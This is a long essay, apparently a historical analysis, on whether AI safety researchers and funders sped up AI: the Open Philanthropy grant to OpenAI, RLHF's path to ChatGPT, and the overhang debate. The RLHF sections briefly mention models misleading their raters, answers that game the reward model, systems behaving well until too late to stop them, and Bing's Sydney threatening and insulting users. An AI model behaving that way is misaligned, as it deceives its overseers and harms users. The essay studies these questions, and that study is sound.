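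Part of this forecast was very good. Few people in early 2017 would have bet that OpenAI would become "extraordinarily important", but Open Philanthropy considered it fairly likely if transformative AI came soon. However, Open Philanthropy's published case doesn't weigh the possibility that its money or approval would speed up AI or intensify competition with DeepMind. The forecast makes this omission more serious, because an organisation important enough to be worth influencing may also be dangerous to strengthen.

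Open Philanthropy knew about the early criticism, since it listed Alexander's essay among its sources. It said it had disagreed with OpenAI's initial emphasis on distributing AI widely, but that OpenAI had since moved towards Open Philanthropy's view. It added that it no longer knew of any clear disagreement between them.

It also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. OpenAI's staff reviewed the explanation before publication. None of this proves that the grant was a favour, and Open Philanthropy deserves credit for disclosing it. But when it judged OpenAI's leaders to be "highly value-aligned with us", it was partly judging friends, and the technical advisers it relied on to rank the laboratories included OpenAI employees.

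### Hoffman's criticism and the replies

Hoffman published *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* within weeks of the announcement. He considered two cases, the first being that OpenAI's research would lead towards superintelligence. DeepMind, he argued, had been so far ahead that it could stop and check its work before doing something dangerous. If OpenAI became a close rival, each laboratory would have to fear that the other would release an unsafe system, and each would trust itself more than it trusted the other. Both would then have a reason to skip precautions, even if everyone involved meant well.

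If the research does not lead there, OpenAI would be harmless as a competitor, but it would draw money, talent and Karnofsky's time away from groups working on the long-term problem, such as MIRI and Bostrom's institute at Oxford. Hoffman thought this was more likely. He had described the race quite accurately but did not expect it, at least not from OpenAI. Anyone who cites him as proof that the harm was foreseeable should add that even he, the grant's sharpest critic, thought a different harm was more likely.

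The essay drew dozens of replies, many from people who knew the laboratories well. One commenter on Hoffman's blog objected that DeepMind already had several rivals. Google Brain, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu all had serious AI groups before OpenAI existed, and Facebook's openly aimed at human-level intelligence. This is a strong argument against the idea that DeepMind had no competitors and could take its time. Estimates by Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, support it. In July 2017 he put Google Brain at around 100,000 graphics processors and Facebook's group at 15,000 to 20,000, while OpenAI had 600.

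Andrew Schreiber, another commenter, agreed that an arms race was coming but blamed AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. AlphaGo had beaten the Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016 and then won 60 games in a row against other professionals. Go matters a great deal in East Asia, and Schreiber expected governments there to respond. He pointed out that Japan was building a supercomputer for machine learning. His argument defends OpenAI fairly well but the community much less well, because DeepMind had got its first money through the community's connections.

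Christiano gave the most careful defence. He had strong reasons to give one, since he worked at OpenAI, advised its funder and was Karnofsky's housemate. He accepted that adding another group generally makes coordination harder, but thought a sufficiently well-intentioned newcomer could improve coordination about as easily as harm it. He then asked Hoffman whether, if he were in Musk's position and believed that Google and DeepMind were likely to do something destructive, he would really leave it to them and hope for the best. If not, the disagreement was about whether OpenAI would be more committed to a good outcome than its rivals.

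That is a fair way to put the question, but it makes the defence depend on people keeping their good intentions through many years of pressure. Christiano also argued that openness was not a worry because a monopoly on AI development had always been an "extremely remote" prospect. That is an equally strong argument against Altman's reason for founding OpenAI, which was to stop Google from developing AGI alone. If a monopoly was never likely, the world needed a counterweight much less than Musk and Altman supposed.

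Christiano conceded that OpenAI was "not investing much in alignment" at the time. Hoffman conceded that OpenAI's researchers would presumably have been doing AI research somewhere else, which implies that founding the company mostly moved researchers around. A commenter on LessWrong estimated that OpenAI's free software tools had made the world "slightly worse" by slightly accelerating progress, but thought the company's growing reputation might make up for this if it spread concern about safety. This modest estimate seems about right for early 2017, when OpenAI had a few dozen employees and no important product.

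Sarah Constantin, a mathematician who wrote for the rationalist blogs, said that the grant looked like nepotism from the outside. She objected that Open Philanthropy had gone straight to a partnership without comparing OpenAI with other groups by any impersonal standard, and that outsiders can hardly check influence that a donor exerts in private. She did not object to funding friends as such. The blogger Aceso Under Glass, who disclosed that she was a friend of Dario Amodei, replied that the other big laboratories belonged to companies or governments and couldn't accept donations. This explains why Open Philanthropy chose OpenAI over Google Brain, but not why it had to give to a leading laboratory at all.

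### How much the money mattered

The grant equaled 3% of the $1 billion in commitments that OpenAI announced at its launch. Some people took this to mean that Open Philanthropy had got a board seat cheaply. Hoffman (2017) argued the opposite in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*. He reasoned that if the money was trivial to OpenAI, OpenAI must have wanted something else, most obviously the approval of the main funder of AI safety. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

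A commenter replied that a billion dollars in pledges is not the same as a billion dollars in the bank. The founders' emails support her point. The $1 billion figure was Musk's idea. In November 2015 he told Brockman that they needed "a much bigger number than $100M" to avoid sounding hopeless next to Google and Facebook, and promised to cover whatever other donors didn't provide. Three months later Altman was asking Musk, his richest backer, for $20 million a year for three years. That total of $60 million was 6% of the announced amount. Open Philanthropy's instalments were half as large as those Altman requested from Musk, and its whole grant was 30% of the $100 million that Musk had thought too small to announce.

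OpenAI's costs give another rough measure of the grant's importance. In July 2017 Sutskever wanted to expand its computing cluster from 600 processors to 5,000, which he thought would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run over the next year. OpenAI then had 55 employees. A year earlier, it had offered new recruits $300,000 in salary and target bonus. If every employee cost that much, the payroll would have been $16.5 million. Together with the cluster, that makes about $34 million, of which $10 million from Open Philanthropy would have covered about 29%. These figures come from plans and offers rather than accounts, but they suggest that the grant mattered perhaps ten times as much to OpenAI as the 3% implies.

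Hoffman replied to the commenter that this only made things worse, since the grant would then have substantially enlarged an organisation that increased the risk. His two arguments count against the grant whatever its size, because a small grant would make OpenAI more respectable and a large one would help it grow. The grant could still be justified if Karnofsky's influence did more good than either effect did harm. Hoffman didn't rule this out, but he thought that a donor who wanted to learn about safety research could fund some.

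The grant's share of OpenAI's income, even if large, does not measure how much the grant accelerated AI, because other donors might have given the money instead. Musk had promised in writing to do so. If he had kept that promise, the grant would have saved him $30 million and changed OpenAI's research very little. In September 2016, Microsoft also offered OpenAI $60 million of computing for $10 million, a discount worth more than the grant.

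OpenAI was also only a small part of the field. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the grant increased OpenAI's output by 30% for three years, and that OpenAI was responsible for 5% of the world's progress towards AGI. The grant would then have added 0.30 × 0.05 = 1.5% to the world's progress each year, which is about five and a half days a year, or 16 days in all. If OpenAI's share was 20%, because it was working on the ideas that later turned out to matter, the total rises to about two months. The calculation leaves out any effect on competitors, who might have worked faster because OpenAI was catching up, and any effect of the endorsement on people deciding where to work.

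The grant's effect on OpenAI's survival is harder to estimate. The founders had already decided that donations would not be enough. Metz and Ghaffary (2024) report in *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* that, according to OpenAI, Musk insisted it raise "billions" to be relevant beside Google. In July 2017, four months after the grant, Brockman was planning to combine research and hardware in a for-profit company from 2018. The grant may therefore have helped OpenAI remain a non-profit a little longer. Without it, OpenAI might have shrunk, or it might have turned to investors sooner, which would hardly have slowed the race.

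Karnofsky later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the grant was meant partly to help with OpenAI's governance at a crucial early time, and he acknowledged that some people think the company has been bad for the world on balance. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter recalled Altman's attitude as being that he would love to have Open Philanthropy join, but "no worries if not". If so, OpenAI did not badly need the money, and Hoffman was wrong to think that Open Philanthropy must have given something undisclosed for the seat. Another commenter warned that it is "pretty tough" to establish what any single board member changed.

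This is a problem for the defence, because Open Philanthropy had justified the grant almost entirely by what it expected the seat to change. In 2017 it had promised to ask whether the partnership was producing "concrete differences" in what OpenAI did. In a 2021 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Alexander Berger, by then Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, repeated a suggestion by the physicist Michael Nielsen that one of the biggest effects of effective altruists' concern about AI had been the creation of DeepMind and OpenAI. Berger did not say that Nielsen was right or that the result was clearly bad, but he said he had not seen effective altruists give the question much attention.

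## 2017 to 2022: Safety researchers, human feedback and the road to ChatGPT

Open Philanthropy wanted Karnofsky on OpenAI's board partly so that he could argue for alignment research. OpenAI's best-known alignment research in those years was on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which it later used to make ChatGPT. Some of the community's most respected safety researchers developed the method, so critics fault members of the community for what they built as well as for whom they introduced or funded.

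### How RLHF works

A language model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. It can then continue almost any passage, but it does not reliably do what a user asks. It may follow a question with three more, because lists of questions are common on the internet.

RLHF corrects this in four steps. Developers have the model write several answers to the same request. People compare the answers and pick the ones they prefer. The developers use these choices to train a second program, the reward model, which predicts how much people would like an answer and can score millions of them, far more than people could compare. They then train the language model by trial and error to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

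The reward model gives each answer a score, r. Developers usually assume that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). That chance is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if A leads by one point and 88% if A leads by two. The developers adjust the reward model until these chances fit the choices people made. In the last step, they train the language model to maximise r minus a penalty, which grows as the language model's answers drift from those it would have given before this step. Without the penalty, training tends to produce odd answers that the reward model overrates and people dislike.

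The main alternative to RLHF is supervised fine-tuning, a kind of imitation learning in which people write good answers and the model learns to copy them. Developers often do this first and then use RLHF. Much of the argument about ChatGPT is over how much RLHF added.

### Why safety researchers wanted it

Paul Christiano, who defended the OpenAI grant in 2017, worked at the company from that year until the start of 2021. A year before ChatGPT was released, Filan (2021) introduced him on a podcast as a researcher who had joined OpenAI to work on alignment and ended up running its language model alignment team.

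Christiano (2023), *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, gives the fullest account of his reasons. He published it on LessWrong less than two months after ChatGPT came out. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI was to have people judge its actions by their likely consequences and train it to take the actions they judged best. He expected this to run into trouble with powerful systems, because people can't judge consequences they don't understand, and because a system might behave well only until it was too late to stop it.

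Christiano was more interested in fixing these problems than in RLHF itself. Researchers called the proposed fixes "scalable oversight", meaning ways for people to supervise systems whose work they cannot judge without help. Christiano proposed iterated amplification, which combines many AI assistants that each handle a small part of a problem. Geoffrey Irving, his colleague at OpenAI, proposed that two AI systems should debate in front of a human judge. Jan Leike, then at DeepMind, wanted AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems. All three schemes involved learning from expensive human judgements, and before 2017 most of the machine learning researchers Christiano talked to thought even the basic version, RLHF, was impractical. He worked on RLHF to prove them wrong and get people started on the harder problems.

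Richard Ngo, who worked on safety at DeepMind from 2018 and joined OpenAI in 2021, takes a much less favourable view in *What just happened?* (2026). He now argues that alignment researchers played a major part in advancing AI capabilities. He considers the RLHF papers impressive engineering, but thinks a far-sighted person who cared only about capabilities would have done much the same work. Even if Christiano's motives were sincere, his results would be just as useful to a company in a race.

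Yudkowsky praised a follow-up project in which Christiano's team used RLHF to train models to summarise text, even though he thought OpenAI's launch had wrecked humanity's chances. He liked the project because the researchers had realised in advance that "this breaks down if you load it too much", and had measured how much. He was praising their foresight, not necessarily RLHF as a whole. When a commenter reminded Ngo of this praise, Ngo said it moved him a little towards thinking RLHF had been a reasonable bet at the time.

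### From toy environments to ChatGPT

Christiano first considered using an algorithm to imitate human feedback. His manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that feedback from real people would be more convincing. Their 2017 paper reported that agents in toy environments had learned simple behaviours from human preferences, and Christiano found the project surprisingly successful. That summer he also tried the method on language models with Alec Radford, the researcher behind OpenAI's first GPT model, but the models were then too weak to give promising results.

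Irving joined in mid-2017 and was even more convinced that language models were the right place to study alignment. In 2018 he started a larger team, which finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. The team had to build a lot of infrastructure for training such models while colleagues were building GPT-2. Irving then left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over, refining the method until it seemed ready for products. Ryan Lowe led the effort to put it into production, which resulted in InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. When Christiano left, Leike came from DeepMind to run the alignment team.

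Meanwhile John Schulman was leading another group at OpenAI that was working on WebGPT, a model that could look things up on the internet. Schulman had been at OpenAI from the beginning and specialised in reinforcement learning, but he had also helped to write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early paper on practical alignment research. Ngo remembers him presenting WebGPT as an alignment project, on the grounds that a model would be more honest if it could check its facts. This argument attracted several researchers who cared about alignment, including Jacob Hilton, Jeff Wu and William Saunders. But a member of OpenAI's reinforcement learning team recalled arguing at the time that it was obviously a poor reason to expect the project to help.

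ChatGPT took much of its code from WebGPT, as Ngo understands it, and ideas and techniques from InstructGPT. A researcher who was on the team around that time described ChatGPT to him as "WebGPT minus the Web". WebGPT already had the question-and-answer format and the RLHF, and OpenAI left out the browsing because it was unreliable.

The evidence that people were motivated by safety gets weaker as the work gets closer to the product. Christiano had been writing about learning from human judgement since 2015, and Irving and Leike had published plans for overseeing stronger systems. Ngo calls Schulman "sympathetic enough" to safety to help write a paper about it, while Christiano thought Schulman mainly wanted to make useful things. Ngo was at OpenAI when ChatGPT came out and doesn't clearly remember whether the team justified the launch in terms of safety. Radford's original idea of training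 a language model on large amounts of text had no connection with alignment, according to Christiano, and neither did the transformer, the Google design that all these models use.

### Amodei's case for larger models

RLHF made language models easier to use, but OpenAI also needed a capable model. Amodei, who ran OpenAI's safety team, pushed hardest to build one. Around 2018, he wrote a long, unreleased document arguing that a "big blob of compute", or a great deal of computing power, would produce most of the progress in AI. He then led the expansion from GPT-1 to GPT-2 and GPT-3. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 10,000 graphics processors, about 17 times as many as it had owned in July 2017.

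Amodei justified this partly as safety research. In 2019 he told the journalist Karen Hao, whose book *Empire of AI* Ngo quotes, that OpenAI wanted a model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". He also told her that nobody knew what AGI would look like, so researchers should practise on systems that presented some of the same difficulties. Irving agreed. His team had struggled to get language models to obey instructions, and he told Mallaby that they eventually decided to "just make the language models stronger". Ngo believes that Amodei also had a competitive motive, which was to increase OpenAI's lead over China.

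Amodei was right that some safety research needed larger models. Christiano's attempt with small ones in 2017 had made no progress. But this argument has no natural stopping point, because researchers have a reason to build a bigger model whenever the current one is too weak to show the problem they want to study. The company can sell the bigger model whether or not they learn anything from it.

It is less clear who else supported the plan. In *The Infinity Machine*, Mallaby writes of GPT-2 that the scaling "favored by Amodei, Irving, and Christiano" became "the starting gun in a destabilizing AI race". Christiano has told Ngo that he did not support that scaling, and Ngo's understanding is that Christiano opposed the strategy inside the company. Christiano has an obvious interest in saying so now, and Ngo could find no public criticism of OpenAI from his time there. But Christiano has also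 counted his "early language model training" at OpenAI among the things he did to speed up AI. Having admitted that, he has less reason to invent a disagreement over GPT-2, so Mallaby was probably wrong to group him with Amodei and Irving, though only documents from the time could settle it.

Ngo originally cited OpenAI's paper on scaling laws as an example of Amodei's unwillingness to hold back even research that would obviously speed up AI. Amodei's team published the paper before he left OpenAI. It showed that language models improve predictably as developers increase data, computing power and model size, and it alerted many academics to the possibility of AGI. A commenter replied to Ngo that OpenAI had held the results back for about six months, and that a well-placed source had said Amodei opposed publishing them. Ngo explained that he had only been guessing from Amodei's position as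 head of the team and senior author. He suspected that the source was being too kind to Amodei, but he withdrew the claim.

### How Irving changed DeepMind

DeepMind had a strong interest in safety but little in language models. Legg had founded two teams there, one for AGI safety and a secretive one, which some employees nicknamed the "danger team", that aimed directly at AGI. Both had trouble recruiting. The AGI team trained virtual characters in simulated worlds, because the few people at DeepMind who thought seriously about AGI mostly believed that an intelligent system needed some kind of body. Hassabis doubted that a program could learn much from language without experiencing the things words refer to. In 2019, Ngo, Leike and a colleague used human feedback there to make virtual characters follow spoken-style instructions rather than to build a chatbot.

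Irving's arrival changed this. According to Mallaby, he knew OpenAI had unreleased models more than ten times larger than GPT-2. He couldn't say so openly, but he could urge his new colleagues to catch up. He argued that language already contains the knowledge of people who have bodies, so a program could learn about the world by reading. In 2020 he and Jack Rae began work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. While others continued to expand Gopher, Irving led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind trained with RLHF and presented as alignment research. Sparrow later contributed to Gemini, Google's main line of models.

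This is one of the clearest cases of a safety researcher spreading the race from one company to another. But OpenAI announced GPT-3 in mid-2020, and DeepMind could hardly have ignored it for long, so Irving probably saved his new employer months rather than years.

People at DeepMind also argued that language models were a safer route to AGI than agents trained mainly by reinforcement learning, so speeding up their development would be good for safety. Ngo finds it hard to believe that this was their motive, since researchers who feared reinforcement learning should have hesitated to apply it to language models. But a researcher could consistently do both, because a language model with some RLHF may still be safer than an agent that has learned everything by trial and error. Ngo's objection is better evidence that people did not think the argument through than that they were insincere.

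### The InstructGPT result

OpenAI's work on InstructGPT showed how much RLHF could improve a language model. The company first trained its models on answers people had written, then trained a reward model to predict which answers people preferred, and finally trained the language models to produce answers the reward model scored highly. Raters preferred the answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. Getting better answers from a much smaller model is valuable to a company that pays for computing every time someone asks a question.

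Ngo quotes this result against Christiano's claim that ChatGPT would have done about as well without RLHF. The AI safety researcher Beth Barnes objected that the result was probably overfitted, because OpenAI had trained the model to please its raters. If the model had learned those raters' tastes, their ratings would overstate how much it had improved for everyone else. Ngo replied that this didn't change his point much. When another commenter asked why not, he conceded that overfitting could "plausibly bring this number a long way down".

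The comparison also may not isolate the effect of RLHF. Ngo adds in brackets that the larger model had already had supervised fine-tuning, but the OpenAI sentence he quotes refers only to GPT-3, the name of the original model. If the raters saw the original model, the result measures the combined effect of supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. It shows that companies had a great deal to gain from teaching models to follow instructions, but not how much of that gain they would have got from supervised training alone.

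### Would supervised training have done as well?

Christiano and Oliver Habryka, who leads the team that runs LessWrong, debated that question. In his essay, Christiano wrote that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now" and that imitation learning worked nearly as well. Habryka said he was very confused by this, because ChatGPT had just been an enormous success and, as far as he could see, RLHF was the only substantial difference between it and GPT-3.

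Christiano answered that three other things mattered more. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to hold a conversation with ordinary users, while its earlier models were meant for software developers. OpenAI had also made ChatGPT very easy to try. And the public had not noticed how good language models had become since 2020, so ChatGPT came as a shock. He thought the effect would have been very similar if OpenAI had trained it only on good examples of dialogue.

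Two OpenAI models seemed to allow a direct test of RLHF's effect, because OpenAI had trained text-davinci-003 with RLHF but not text-davinci-002. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference, while others in the thread found the newer model, or ChatGPT itself, much better at conversation. Neither side could draw a firm conclusion, because the two models may have been trained on different text. OpenAI had also trained the older model on answers that people had rated highly. That was a simpler form of human feedback, so the model was a poor example of what a company would have built if nobody had worked on learning from human ratings.

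A second test came in February 2023, when Microsoft released a chatbot for its search engine Bing. The chatbot, known as Sydney after its internal name, soon became notorious for threatening and insulting users. Habryka relied on a guess by the writer Gwern that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF, and concluded that RLHF was the difference between a product a company could sell and one it couldn't. Christiano thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly. He pointed out that Sydney kept repeating itself, while text-davinci-002 and Google's chatbot LaMDA did not, although neither had used RLHF. Ngo later cited Sydney as a model without RLHF, treating Gwern's guess as established fact.

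One commenter suggested that RLHF might prevent many of a model's bad answers while doing little to improve its good ones, which would explain why the standard tests showed only a modest gain. It would also make RLHF more important commercially than Christiano allowed, since a large company worries most about the worst thing its chatbot might say. Hassabis seems to support Habryka too. He had expected Sparrow to fail because the method seemed too easy, and he later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot". But he was comparing it with "raw networks", so his remark has the same weakness as the InstructGPT result. RLHF probably made ChatGPT more reliable and easier to release, but the evidence does not show that a chatbot without it would have failed.

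### Would somebody else have developed it?

Christiano said he had always thought RLHF was inevitable. His team worked on it before it mattered commercially, and he argued that someone else would have done so once it did. He thought Schulman in particular would have turned to language models after GPT-3 and done RLHF "or something else equally good".

Habryka did not find this example convincing, because Schulman was himself partly motivated by safety and might have stopped if someone had convinced him that RLHF would help to commercialise AI. Habryka looked for an RLHF team with no connection to Christiano's and could not find one. Anthropic and DeepMind both had RLHF teams, but many of Anthropic's staff had come from OpenAI, and Irving led the team at DeepMind. Habryka also pointed to the delay between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, which he put at a year and a half. It was nearly two and a half years,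 which strengthens his argument.

As with DeepMind's first funding, the argument that somebody else would have done it is a better defense of Christiano than of the safety community. Irving or Schulman would probably have done similar work if he had stayed out. But if everyone who worried about AI risk had stayed out, those obvious candidates would have been missing too. LaMDA is the best evidence that people outside the community would have done the work anyway. Google had a capable chatbot by early 2022 without using RLHF, though it had not put it on general release, and it would have had strong reasons to look for ways to control what the chatbot said.

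Habryka also recalled repeatedly arguing, in the two years before ChatGPT, that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling AI. He remembered Christiano replying that this was unlikely, because if RLHF were so valuable, more people who cared only about capabilities would be working on it. Habryka admitted that his memory might be wrong. If it is accurate, he predicted the commercial effect, and his opponents failed to see it while they still had time to change course.

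### How much did ChatGPT speed things up?

Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities research as an extra $10 billion of investment. Christiano called this unreasonable. He suspected that if one credited every important event in AI on the same scale, the total would far exceed all actual investment.

Habryka then explained his estimate. He put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, using a very broad definition. He thought it could vary by about 50% from year to year and that successful products explained about half of this variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion. To attribute $10 billion to ChatGPT, he had to credit it with 8% to 20% of that amount, which he thought was reasonable for by far the biggest AI product in years. Another commenter thought his totals were much too high and guessed that the large technology companies would together spend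 closer to $50 billion.

Once he saw how broadly Habryka defined investment, Christiano was willing to accept the $10 billion figure. It was an increase of only 2% to 5%, which he thought would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Overall, he guessed that AGI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. Habryka's estimate was 8 to 16 weeks. He thought that money following ChatGPT would be three to five times as harmful as ordinary AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards AGI, and he saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race much worse.

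These figures are for ChatGPT as a whole. Habryka gave RLHF at least half the credit for ChatGPT's impact, so on his estimate RLHF would account for at least 4 to 8 weeks. Christiano made what he called a wild guess about his influence between 2017 and 2020 in a footnote he added to his essay much later. He thought he had probably been among the hundred people who did most to speed up AI, but not the top ten, and that he had accelerated progress by a few tenths of a percent. Over four years, 0.3% is just over four days, which agrees with his conclusion that he brought powerful AI forward by "a few days".

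All these numbers are guesses, and the two men made most of them within a few months of the event. Acceleration may also be the wrong thing to measure, because adding two of the richest companies in the world to a race can do harm beyond speeding it up by a few weeks. Habryka was at least as worried that ChatGPT had drawn Google and Microsoft into a direct contest. He considered both less careful than the existing AGI laboratories, and thought regulation would be harder to pass with both in the race. In the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he quoted an estimate by UBS analysts that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in two months, faster than any consumer application before it. He then raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half.

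### What did safety gain?

Christiano defended RLHF by arguing that researchers can't make much progress on hard alignment problems until they have dealt with the easy ones. He thought few people would listen to a warning that RLHF will eventually fail if nobody had tried it. By building it, researchers could look for real examples of models misleading the people who rate them, and learn how to turn an idea on paper into something that works. In response to the worry that RLHF hides problems by making a bad model look good, he said researchers could still train models without it, or give them deliberately weak supervision and see what goes wrong.

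A sceptic in the same discussion argued that if companies would have adopted RLHF anyway, developing it for safety had achieved nothing. Christiano replied that doing something sooner, and in a different way, matters. That is true of the harm as well as the benefit. If RLHF came a year early, both companies building products and safety researchers moving on to the next problem gained a year, and the safety community benefited overall only if its researchers used that year better than the companies did.

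Christiano himself gave some reason to doubt that they did. He said the argument against his impact that he found most compelling was that most of the planned follow-up work didn't do well on GPT-3 and only started to work with stronger models. He had expected debate and similar methods to show interesting results on one of the smaller GPT-3 models, and was wrong by "about 2 orders of magnitude", or a factor of 100. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on approaches that worked at a smaller scale. Ngo thinks the promised next step never really came. He knows of only two serious attempts at it at OpenAI, and says neither got far.

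Ngo also complains that Christiano's essay was too defensive. Its original version did not mention ChatGPT, and Christiano did not discuss the InstructGPT result, although both were obvious evidence about the commercial value of his work. That criticism is fair, but Christiano conceded in the comments that the best argument that safety researchers had done harm was that they had helped to train language models in the first place, "not the RLHF stuff". If he is right, the critics should focus more on Amodei's case for larger models and Irving's work at DeepMind.

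### The overhang argument

Christiano also argued that avoiding RLHF might itself have been dangerous, because it could have created an overhang, meaning unused potential that someone can later exploit quickly. Without RLHF, he argued, people would have underestimated language models for longer. Progress would have been slower for a while, then faster and more abrupt once companies recognised the models' potential. He applied the same reasoning to spending. If the first AI able to transform society costs $1 billion to train, companies can still increase their spending tenfold, perhaps in a hurry, whereas if it costs $10 billion, they will already have used up much of their room to spend more.

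The argument makes sense only if the last stretch before dangerous AI matters more than the years before it. Christiano thought it did, because he expected most of the effective safety work to happen when researchers could study systems that were close to dangerous. To illustrate with invented dates, suppose that without early work on RLHF, the first really useful AI assistant would appear in 2028 and the first dangerous system in 2030, but with it, they would appear in 2024 and 2029. The dangerous system would then arrive a year sooner, but researchers would have five years instead of two to study realistic systems, a trade many people would accept.

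The example depends on the second date moving much less than the first. Ngo objects that it would probably move a good deal, since earlier work gives later researchers more to build on and a successful product attracts money. If the early assistant brings in enough investment to produce the dangerous system in 2026, researchers still have only two years to study the assistant, and they have lost four years of preparation.

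Defenders reply that Ngo is answering a different argument. One commenter said that nobody had denied that capabilities work brings AGI closer. The claim was that if AI reaches a given level earlier, it will improve more slowly from there because the world will have fewer chips. This position is coherent, but the same commenter admitted that impressive products could weaken it by encouraging companies to build more hardware.

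There is good reason to think this has happened. Ngo cites figures showing that AI investment accounted for 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, and that five technology companies now spend more on buildings and equipment than the world invests in producing oil and natural gas. Another commenter answered that chip factories are already at full capacity, so more money can't produce more chips any sooner. That may be true for a year or two, but the argument is about longer periods, in which companies can build new factories.

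The overhang argument also becomes weaker the more widely people apply it. Christiano applied it to RLHF, to spending on training, and to language models that act on their own, where he compared low investment to "dry tinder". Altman applied it to progress in algorithms. Each version relies on something else remaining scarce enough to slow AI down later. If safety-minded people speed up algorithms, investment and public understanding of AI, each assuming the others will stay scarce, little remains to slow AI down. Ngo says he stopped believing Altman meant the argument when he heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would create the surplus of computing power Altman had warned about.

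Another difficulty is that AI might soon improve itself mainly by writing better software, without needing many more chips. Ngo thinks anyone who expects this can no longer justify past acceleration as a way of using up spare hardware. His critics answer that software improvement would still be slower with fewer chips, so reaching that stage early would still help. Another commenter accepted this in principle, but thought it somewhat more likely than not that AI would start improving its own software before companies had used up the spare hardware, and while they were adding more at close to the fastest rate. In that case, the commenter said, people who hurried to avoid an overhang chose almost the worst possible time, though it was too early to be sure. Sam Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic working on scalable oversight and defends most of Christiano's other reasoning, agrees that the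 overhang arguments look "bad or half-baked in retrospect".

Even in 2023, Christiano claimed only that overhang would cancel "most of the benefits" of going slower. By his own account, slowing down would still have done some good, so the case for RLHF depended on what safety researchers learned from it.

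## 2023: After ChatGPT, insiders make the charge in public

While Habryka was arguing with Christiano about RLHF in January 2023, he was preparing to close a large office that his team ran for people working on AI risk. He had come to suspect that this community was making the danger worse. Hoffman and other early critics had mostly blamed OpenAI and its funder, but in the four months after ChatGPT came out, several insiders began to ask in public whether the community as a whole had done harm.

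### Why the community had avoided a fight

Safety researchers and the people building AI were often friends, and sometimes housemates. Scott Alexander made fun of this in an August 2022 essay (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2022). He wrote that AI safety already worked as if oil companies and environmental activists all belonged to one "fossil fuel community". In that community, Exxon would work on "fossil fuel capabilities" and Greenpeace on "fossil fuel safety". They would go to the same parties, and Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron.

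Alexander still saw reasons not to fight the labs. Katja Grace (2022) summarized them that December in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, in order to dispute them. One was that safety advocates would mostly slow progress in the United States, so people elsewhere would get to AGI first and everything would depend on their competence. Another was that the labs' goodwill helped safety researchers get a hearing there.

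Grace ran AI Impacts, a research group based in the office that Habryka was about to close. She argued that people who fear a machine that could wipe out humanity can either try to build a safer one first or try to stop anyone from building one, at least while nobody knows how dangerous it would be. She thought the second option was obviously worth considering, but found that hardly anyone around her was interested in it. She admitted that she saw a big community through a "one-person window".

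The arms-race objection has some merit, because a slowdown in one country delays AI by only about as long as that country's lead, or somewhat longer if its rivals were copying it. But the objection assumes that a careful winner could control what it built. If nobody could, letting a rival win would be no worse than winning.

Social pressure also kept criticism quiet. *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (Habryka and Pace, 2023) reports that several influential people had asked Habryka to delete LessWrong posts or threaten their authors with moderation. Some of the posts argued that OpenAI did not take alignment seriously. None of these people had first tried to answer the posts in the comments.

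ChatGPT weakened the case for staying on good terms with the labs. In January 2023, Microsoft announced a new multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI. Good relations with OpenAI had not prevented the competition between Microsoft and Google that worried Habryka. Altman's February post about Yudkowsky came close to what the critics had been saying.

### Closing the Lightcone Offices

Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, opened the offices in Berkeley in August 2021 and gave free desks and meals to people working on AI risk, effective altruism or rationality. Between 500 and 600 people used the offices in all, including guests. Rent cost about $70,000 a month, food and drink $35,000 and contractors $5,000. With staff time, that comes to about $1.4 million a year.

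On January 26, 2023, Habryka's colleague Ben Pace told members that the offices would close by the end of March. He repeated the announcement in LessWrong's *Open and Welcome Thread February 2023*, but he and Habryka did not publish their reasons until March 14, the day OpenAI released GPT-4. Their post consisted mostly of messages they had written to members. One reader was startled that the suggestion that the community might have done enormous harm was "buried in a post about closing offices". A member of the team replied that they were still working out what they thought and had not wanted to spend weeks agonising over the wording.

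Habryka wrote that the offices were valuable only if the community was "roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems". He no longer trusted that it was, and he thought it was too likely to be doing harm for him to justify helping it grow almost indiscriminately.

His most serious claim was that people worried about AGI had been responsible for "a very substantial fraction of progress towards AGI". He thought warnings about AGI had mostly made people excited about it and keen to build it first. He also suspected that people who think about AGI all day are better at advancing it than the average AI researcher, though he acknowledged that the community might simply attract clever people who are open to strange ideas. In January he added that the community and its ideas had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He would have felt better about a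 world without any of them, but he was "quite uncertain".

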